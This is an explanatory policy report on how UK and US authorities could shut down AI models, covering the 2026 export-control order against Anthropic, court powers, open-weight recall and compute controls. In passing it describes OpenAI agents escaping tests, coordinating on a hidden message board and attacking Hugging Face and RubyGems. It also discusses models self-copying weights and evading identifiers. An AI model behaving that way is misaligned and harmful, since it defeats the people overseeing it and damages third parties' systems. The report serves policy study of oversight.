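The UK's quickest legal means of stopping an AI system is probably the Data Protection Act 2018. The data protection regulator can issue an enforcement notice requiring a company to stop processing personal data. The company normally has time to appeal before it must comply, but in an urgent case the regulator can demand compliance after 24 hours. In October 2023, the regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over the chatbot in its Snapchat app. Snap revised its risk assessment, and the regulator closed the case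 in May 2024 without ordering Snap to stop processing data.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a judge to order internet providers and app stores to cut off a service that breaks its duties, or to order payment companies and advertisers to stop supporting it. In urgent cases the judge can make an interim order before Ofcom has proved the breach. Parliament wrote the Act for social media, search engines and pornography sites, so some chatbots did not fit its definitions. The government promised in February 2026 to close this gap. Even with that change, the Act concerns harmful content, so it would be of little help against an agent that breaks into computers.

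Product safety rules let authorities suspend the sale of a dangerous consumer product while they investigate it, and recall it if necessary. These rules suit a robot or a toy with a chatbot, but they probably don't cover a model that companies rent over the internet.

The broadest power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the British government can make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities or requisition property. Such regulations could presumably order a British data centre to switch off its servers. The need must be urgent and existing law inadequate, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so officials would be trying them for the first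 time in a crisis. This is one argument for an amendment in Parliament that would create an explicit power over data centres. An emergency order would reach only servers in Britain, and many of the models that British people use also run in other countries.

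## What can the US government order, and what happened when it did?

The US government has no law written for shutting down AI models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of the world's most capable models offline within hours. The department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. These controls let the department act immediately and in private, although several lawyers doubt that they cover the use of a model over the internet. Most of the government's other powers are slower or would cut off only some of a model's users.

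### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

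Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's report on the letter.

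| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, late evening | Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets vetted institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
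| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The letter did not order a shutdown, and US citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order applied at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. With a few days' notice, it might have kept some business customers connected by checking their employees' nationality.

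Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* gives the time the letter arrived, but the company has not published when it finished disabling the models. Kahn (2026), in a Fortune article timed at 12:25 am, reported that Anthropic had disabled them late on Friday. If it finished before midnight, the shutdown took at most 6 hours and 39 minutes. The shutdown evidently included the versions sold through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, because Anthropic later had to restore those separately. OpenAI needed ten days in July to find and stop every known checkpoint of an internal model, so a public product seems easier to withdraw than scattered research copies.

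Customers got no notice, but Anthropic had some informal warning. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Restarting took much longer than stopping. After two weeks of daily talks, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), included a list of approved entities, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The approval also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because the government could choose who used it.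 The public waited another five days for Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. By then Anthropic had promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to supply computing power for government research. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* points out that the department set no criteria for reimposing them.

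### The disputed jailbreak

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had found one for Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so the warning did not come from an obvious enemy of the company.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

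Anthropic described a narrow technique that essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In its statement of 12 June, it said the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which made the finding more serious. But Anthropic said every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

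If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what was in Amazon's report. Officials could reasonably have worried that the same technique would get something worse out of the model. Anthropic eventually made a modest fix by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The published evidence fits Anthropic's account better than Sacks's, although the government may have had other evidence that it did not publish.

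No other department formally reviewed the order before Lutnick sent it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the law did not require one to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to review a letter like Lutnick's, which created the need for a licence. Skipping review saves time in an emergency, but in this case it also meant that nobody outside Commerce had to check whether older models could do the same.

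### How export law came to cover a chatbot

Lutnick's order combined several rules:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. One section allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
2. Under the regulations that implement the Act, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which informs it that particular exports now need a licence. The letter is private and takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires.
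3. Lutnick cited a rule that allows such letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
4. The deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is why the order could apply to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

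BIS had used these letters before. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of federal powers, recounts that in August 2022 BIS used one to require Nvidia to get a licence before selling certain advanced chips to China and Russia. The letters typically name a product and particular buyers or countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world. That breadth is hard to reconcile with a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries.

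The greater doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on BIS's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

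The government has two plausible replies. One is that users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a vast number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule exempts software in the form that computers run, even though experts can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make the software an export, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model an export either.

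The other reply is that some of the model's answers may themselves be technology under export law, which defines the term to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this argument could support a control on dangerous answers. To justify barring foreigners from every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

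A control on the weights themselves would have a stronger legal basis, because weights are clearly technology and can be copied. But the public could keep using a dangerous model, because the control would affect only the foreign employees who handle its weights, including some of the researchers best placed to fix it.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS explicit power over remote use. Mayer Brown infers that legislators believed BIS lacked this power. A pending bill is fairly weak evidence of what existing law means, since Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. The government will find it harder to dismiss BIS's own opinions.

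*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, questioned the new use of export law. Five days later, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the company's request, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

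These doubts did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A company that deliberately breaks export law risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and the people responsible risk up to 20 years in prison. An "is informed" letter is therefore a fast way to stop a model, even if a court would eventually find the letter unlawful.

### How far the precedent goes

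The June case showed for the first time that a cooperative company can withdraw a leading hosted model worldwide within hours of an order. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI system that misbehaves on its own could be shut down, because the government was worried about what people might do with the model.

The withdrawal was also about as easy as one of this size could be. The models had been public for three days, as long as Meta's Galactica in 2022, so few businesses had probably come to depend on them. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers could go back to the one they had used the week before. Customers still complained, and allied governments lost a tool they were using to defend their networks, but the pressure to restore service would have been much greater if Anthropic had switched off all its models.

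Export law is also poorly suited to loss of control because it regulates who receives a technology rather than whether it runs. If Commerce had learned on 12 July that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, it could have sent OpenAI a similar letter barring foreigners from the models. OpenAI would have had to remove its foreign researchers from the project, but American staff could have kept the tests running. Commerce might have argued that an agent working on a foreign server was itself an export, but nobody has tested that theory. If Anthropic builds a way to check nationality, the next order of this kind may leave the model running for every American.

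### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the order's main instruction was for a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. Just Security notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, and argues that the president could not have imposed one without a statute to support it.

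The June letter made the voluntary framework harder to refuse. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. No order was published, but the administration had pressured OpenAI to do this, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next laboratory cooperate. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that laboratories had now seen that his bureau could restrict their models if they ignored the framework.

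The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "'voluntary' in name only". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones.

The framework probably helps stop dangerous systems mainly by giving early warning. If government testers find a serious fault before release, the company can hold the model back without disconnecting any users. The framework gives officials no new power over a model that is already running, so after release they would have to use another export letter or one of the powers below. The proposed shutdown laws address whether officials should have this much discretion.

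### Other federal powers

No existing power was designed to stop an AI model. The table includes the ones that come closest, along with state and private lawsuits.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Could it stop a running model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Risk that an item will reach certain foreign military intelligence services | Immediate | For foreigners, if remote use is an export |
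| Defense Production Act | The president considers an order necessary for national defence | Probably days; nobody has used it this way | Indirectly, by diverting its servers to other work |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | As soon as the president signs an order | Only where a foreign person or country is involved |
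| Communications Act, section 606(c) | War or a declared national emergency | Potentially immediate | Perhaps, by closing a data centre |
| Federal Trade Commission | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Days or weeks for an urgent injunction; months or years for a settlement | Yes, and it can require deletion |
| Exclusion from federal supply chains | Risk of sabotage or subversion of government systems | Hours for office tools; months for military systems | Only in government work |
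| State attorney general | A breach of state law | Days or weeks for an urgent injunction | Yes, if a judge agrees |
| Private lawsuit | A legal claim and a threat of irreparable harm | Hours or days for a temporary order | Yes, if a judge agrees |

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put government orders first. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that agencies routinely require companies to prioritise orders, but have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. The government could try to use either power to stop a model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests ordering a company to prioritise work other than developing a dangerous model, or allocating chips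 only to companies that meet safety conditions. In an emergency, officials might also use the Act to commandeer the servers running a model. Courts would probably be sceptical of such uses, because Congress passed the Act to increase production. The Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, and as of February 2026 the latest extension ran only to September.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, would work better against a foreign model than against an American one. The president could, for instance, ban American companies from hosting a Chinese developer's service. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. In 2020 Trump used the Act to ban new downloads of TikTok, and a judge blocked the ban hours before it was due to start, partly because of that exemption. The Supreme Court also narrowed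 the Act's reach in February 2026, when it struck down most of the emergency tariffs Trump had based on it.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in US law to a power to close a data centre. In a national emergency, it lets the president close or take control of devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away. Congress was thinking of radio stations that might guide enemy bombers. Servers emit some radiation, but a judge would be unlikely to see them as navigational aids. No president has used the power against computers. A president might still try it in an extreme emergency, since the servers would be off by the time a court ruled.

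The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than any other US agency in making companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, and made it delete the images it had collected and the models built from them. Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology in 2020, so the order did not shut down a system in use.

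The FTC can act faster by asking a federal judge for an injunction while it prepares its case. It would have to show that the model's developer deceives consumers, or causes them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. This would be easy to show for a chatbot that drains its users' bank accounts, but much harder for an agent that attacks a foreign company's servers during an internal test. The commission has also become less willing to intervene. In December 2025, it cancelled its 2024 order against the AI writing tool Rytr, saying that the order burdened innovation.

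### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government can also stop using a model, as it did with Anthropic's models in February 2026 after a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would either exclude it as a security risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without those limits. The two threats contradict each other, since excluding the company implies that Claude is dangerous, while compelling it to supply Claude implies that the government can't do without it.

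Anthropic did not give in, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes that each let the government exclude suppliers from sensitive purchases. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

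The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days. An agency can block a website in minutes, but the military and its contractors had built Claude into systems that would need to be redesigned.

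The courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had acted without giving it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, although the statute allows exclusion only if milder measures are not reasonably available. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The same court had earlier declined to suspend that designation while the case went on because it did not want to manage military procurement during an armed conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

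Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The two rulings came 177 and 206 days after Hegseth made the designations. That timetable is discouraging for a company that believes a government order is mistaken, but reassuring for a government facing a real emergency.

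A Pentagon official had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that once Anthropic has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut down that model, or see what users ask it. The appeals court nevertheless accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

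A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week later the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments in just this way. The memorandum makes sense for a military that fears losing a tool in battle, but if Claude malfunctioned inside a Pentagon system, an order to Anthropic would accomplish nothing, and the Pentagon would have to stop it using its own controls.

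### State officials and courts

State attorneys general can act under consumer protection laws that are often broader than the FTC's. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general and some city attorneys ask a judge to halt any unlawful or unfair business practice. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used it to sue the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude images of real people. Within a year, ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. Such lawsuits are useful against small and often anonymous operators, but far too slow to stop an AI agent that is breaking into computers.

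An urgent court order can be much faster. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days and can bind anyone who knowingly helps the defendant.

Courts have already stopped malicious software by ordering its internet addresses disconnected. In February 2010, Microsoft persuaded a judge in Virginia to secretly order the company that runs the .com registry to disconnect 277 addresses. Criminals were using them to control Waledac, a network of hijacked computers. Microsoft did not know the criminals' names, so it sued them as "John Does".

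A victim of a runaway AI agent could try the same approach. When agents flooded RubyGems with malicious packages in May 2026, the registry could have sued unknown defendants and asked a judge to order cloud or network companies to disconnect the agents. That might have stopped the attack, but only through the channels RubyGems could identify. To stop the model behind the attack, the judge would have needed to know that the model belonged to OpenAI, which nobody outside the company worked out until September. Courts depend on others to detect harm and trace it to its source, and those were the slowest steps in the 2026 incidents.

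On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger their technology poses to humanity.

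Those warnings make it hard for the defendants to dismiss the risk as invented, but the plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any such loss. An advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to spend its own resources responding to the practice. Even then, the judge would have to decide which models are too advanced and what would make them safe enough, and judges usually leave such decisions to legislatures.

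If the suit succeeded, it would bind five competitors at once. That would partly answer Anthropic's argument that a company which pauses alone lets less careful rivals set the pace, although developers in China would be free to continue. But the suit targets the development of new models, so the plaintiffs could win everything they ask for without shutting down any model now in use.

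## Can a shutdown order reach every copy?

A shutdown order can reach the copies that identifiable companies run, usually within hours or days, but not copies whose holders are unknown, outside the authority's jurisdiction or unwilling to obey. Anthropic was able to withdraw two models worldwide in one evening in June 2026 because their public versions ran on its own servers and a few cloud platforms. A developer that had published its model's weights could have shut down its own service just as fast, but other people's copies would have kept running.

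### Where the copies are

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Whom an authority can order to stop it | How anyone would know it had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer's records; outsiders can check that the service no longer answers |
| A cloud platform that resells the model | The platform, at the developer's request or on its own | Either company | The platform's records |
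| A private installation on a customer's servers | The customer | The customer, if the authority knows who it is | The customer's word, or an inspection |
| A phone, car or robot | The owner, or the manufacturer through an update | The manufacturer | Devices report that they have installed the update |
| Open weights | Anyone who runs a copy, or the company hosting it | Download sites, hosting companies and known users | Nobody could check every copy |
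| Stolen or self-copied weights | Whoever holds the copy or owns the servers | The servers' owner, once somebody finds them | Nobody could, without knowing how many copies exist |

Outsiders can easily check that a developer's service has stopped, but this doesn't show whether copies are still running inside the company. OpenAI found a running checkpoint in late July 2026, four days after it had stopped the main model.

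Shutting down a model takes an extra step when it runs on a cloud platform. Amazon copies outside developers' models into accounts that those developers cannot enter, which keeps customers' data private. The developer therefore has to ask Amazon to withdraw a model, and an authority that needs to act quickly should probably send its order to both companies at the same time.

Private installations are harder to shut down because the developer may have no connection to them. Google, for example, sells a version of its Gemini models that customers can run on their own premises without an internet connection. As the Pentagon dispute showed, a developer may be unable to see what such a copy is doing. One remedy is an expiring licence, under which the software stops unless the developer renews it. If licences last 30 days and renewal dates are evenly spread, refusing all renewals would stop half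 the installations within 15 days and the rest by day 30. Daily licences would stop them all within a day, but a hospital could then lose its system because a renewal message failed to arrive.

A manufacturer can send an update that removes the model from its devices, but a phone that is switched off or has updates disabled won't install it. The models on phones are much smaller than frontier models, so an emergency order is less likely to target them.

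### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to stop a model whose weights have leaked. In this invented example, the developer's own service carries 60% of the model's traffic, cloud platforms 25%, private servers 10% and uncontrolled copies 5%.

The developer's service stops within an hour. The clouds are half stopped after an hour and fully stopped after a day. No private servers stop in the first hour, but 40% have stopped after a day and 90% after a week. To find the share of traffic still running, multiply each kind of deployment's share by the fraction of it that has not yet stopped, then add the results:

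running share = Σ (share of traffic × fraction not yet stopped)

After an hour, for instance, this is (60% × 0) + (25% × 0.5) + (10% × 1) + (5% × 1) = 27.5%.

| Deployment | Before the order | After an hour | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloud platforms | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Private servers | 10% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Uncontrolled copies | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
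| Total still running | 100% | 27.5% | 11% | 6% |

Even if every cloud platform and private server stopped in the first minute, the uncontrolled 5% of the traffic would still be running a week later. Faster compliance is still worth having because it reduces the harm done in the first hours.

The floor may also rise, because people who lose a service look for another. If a tenth of the traffic that had stopped by the end of the week moved to uncontrolled copies, those copies would carry 14.4% of the original traffic instead of 5%, and the total still running would be 15.4%.

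Something like this may have happened on a small scale after the order against Anthropic. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers anywhere could download it and run it on their own hardware. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as a deliberate response. The timing may have been deliberate, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order. The paper also reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth probably had other causes, such as low prices. Still, a customer cut off from an American model now has plenty of alternatives that no American order can switch off.

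Traffic is also a poor measure of danger. The 5% might be hobbyists writing poems or include the criminal group the authority was worried about. The people with the strongest reasons to keep a dangerous model running are the most likely to have a private copy.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

The weights of an open model are an ordinary file. Anyone who has downloaded it can run it without contacting the developer, so the developer has no connection to cut and no complete list of who has a copy. Deleting the file from a download site prevents only new downloads from that site. Meta had given the weights of LLaMA only to approved researchers, but in March 2023 somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. When Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, users turned to copies that other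 people had kept.

A download site can find exact copies of a model by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. But compressing a model or training it a little further changes the fingerprint, and people routinely do both for innocent reasons. People can also remove the model's safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that such safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

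The law does not help much either. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence with no clause for revoking permission. Even if a court found a way to revoke the licence, it would still have to find the users. The EU AI Act defines the recall of a system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return or disablement. The developer of an open system might therefore satisfy a recall order by deleting its own files and asking everyone else to do the same.

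The best time to stop an open model is before its weights are released. The Chinese company Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). During those 12 days, an order to one company could have prevented the model's spread. A rule requiring developers to offer every open model only as a hosted service for a period before releasing its weights would give authorities a similar opportunity each time. The period would have to be long enough for faults to appear, and 12 days may be too short. OpenAI's agents were using their improvised message board for about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

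### How much time a stop buys

The purpose of a shutdown determines whether open-weight models matter to it. If one model has a fault, such as a tendency to break out of its tests, stopping that model's copies solves the problem, and an equally capable rival may not have the fault. But if the purpose is to keep a dangerous ability away from the public, the order works only until somebody releases an open model with the same ability.

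| Estimate | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best model; 177 days for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| AISI, on a model from June 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's current score. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap is probably larger. Cyber ability matters more here because the June order was about cyberattacks. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives the longer estimate for that gap. AISI found that the cyber gap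 had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's later, slightly longer figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

Raschka's figures also show roughly what the June order could have achieved. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, matches the general score of Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher, and its weights came out on 4 November, 145 days after the order. So even a permanent ban would have kept that level of general ability from the public for less than five months. If open models trail by six to seven months in cyber ability, one that matches Fable 5 at cyberattacks should appear between early December 2026 and early January 2027.

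A few months can be valuable if people use them to repair vulnerable software, but open models can already do real damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's later model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An authority that learned of this could only press for faster updates, because it could not withdraw GLM-5.3.

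### Cutting off computing power

Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and running a capable model takes expensive hardware. Authorities that cannot find every copy could therefore still order data centres and cloud companies to stop running the model.

The largest open models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At half a byte each, a common level of compression, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes. Nvidia's B300, a leading AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would occupy six of them. Serving the public takes far more chips. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled the previous version, Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing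 the race*).

Many businesses that use open models rent them from specialised hosting companies instead of buying chips. Orders to these companies could end much of the commercial use of an open model within a day or so. In the worked example, this would move part of the uncontrolled 5% into the cloud row.

Control over computing power is much less effective against a determined group. A server with eight B300 chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is too much for most individuals, but a criminal organisation or a small company could easily afford one. No cloud company could disconnect a server in a private building. The hardware requirement also falls quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that is still true, control over computing power can restrict access to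 a given level of ability for about a year, after which anyone with a good gaming computer can run a model that capable.

Stolen weights raise the same issue. A thief, or a model that had copied itself, would need somewhere to run the copy and some way to pay for it. Transferring a 1.5-terabyte file would take three hours and 20 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A developer that limits outgoing traffic from the servers holding its weights could stretch this to weeks and have a decent chance of noticing the transfer. Once the copy is out, it may end up on hacked machines whose owners would probably be glad to switch it off but don't know it is there and would have to be told.

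The AI Act mainly imposes duties on those who develop, supply or operate AI, so it largely doesn't cover a company that only rents out servers. An authority would need some other law to give such a company an order.

### Identifying customers, agents and chips

A cloud company can disconnect a model only if it knows which customer is running it. The company can see how many chips a customer rents and how heavily it uses them, but large models look much alike from outside, and customers often encrypt their data. Three kinds of identification could help.

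The simplest measure is to make cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring this of American cloud companies for their foreign customers, and requiring them to report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would have missed a customer that downloaded a trained model and only ran it. Identity checks would at least give an authority someone to contact, but they are weak against shell companies, and against an agent using stolen credentials, because the verified customer is then the victim.

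An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's requests that names the agent and its operator, preferably with a digital signature to prevent forgery. It would mainly speed up attribution. After the RubyGems attack, outsiders took four months to publish convincing evidence linking it to OpenAI. With a signed label, they could have made the connection the same day. But an agent that has escaped from a test has no reason to carry its label, so the scheme works only if websites refuse or restrict unlabelled agents. Those rules would also block or restrict many harmless programs, and some agents would pretend to be people.

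Chips could also have built-in controls. A chip might estimate its location by measuring how long signals take to reach known servers. Nvidia has developed optional software that does this. A stricter design would require a chip to obtain a new licence every few weeks or stop working. Authorities could then disable a server by withholding its licence, even if it was in a building they could not enter or a country that ignored their orders.

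The stricter design has serious drawbacks. The millions of chips already in use do not have it, and China is making more of its own. A licence also applies to the whole chip, not to the model running on it, so refusing one could shut down a hospital's software along with the rogue agent on the same server. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, since Chinese officials had just questioned it about possible back doors. The objection is still sound, because anyone who stole the key that signs the licences could switch off a large part of the world's AI. Location checks carry less of this risk and seem a better place to start, although they show only where a chip is, not what it is doing.

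### Orders across borders

An order is most effective in the country where the developer has its staff and servers. Authorities elsewhere can usually remove the service from their own markets, as Italy did with ChatGPT, but they can't make a foreign company stop running the model altogether. People in those markets can also get around the block with a VPN.

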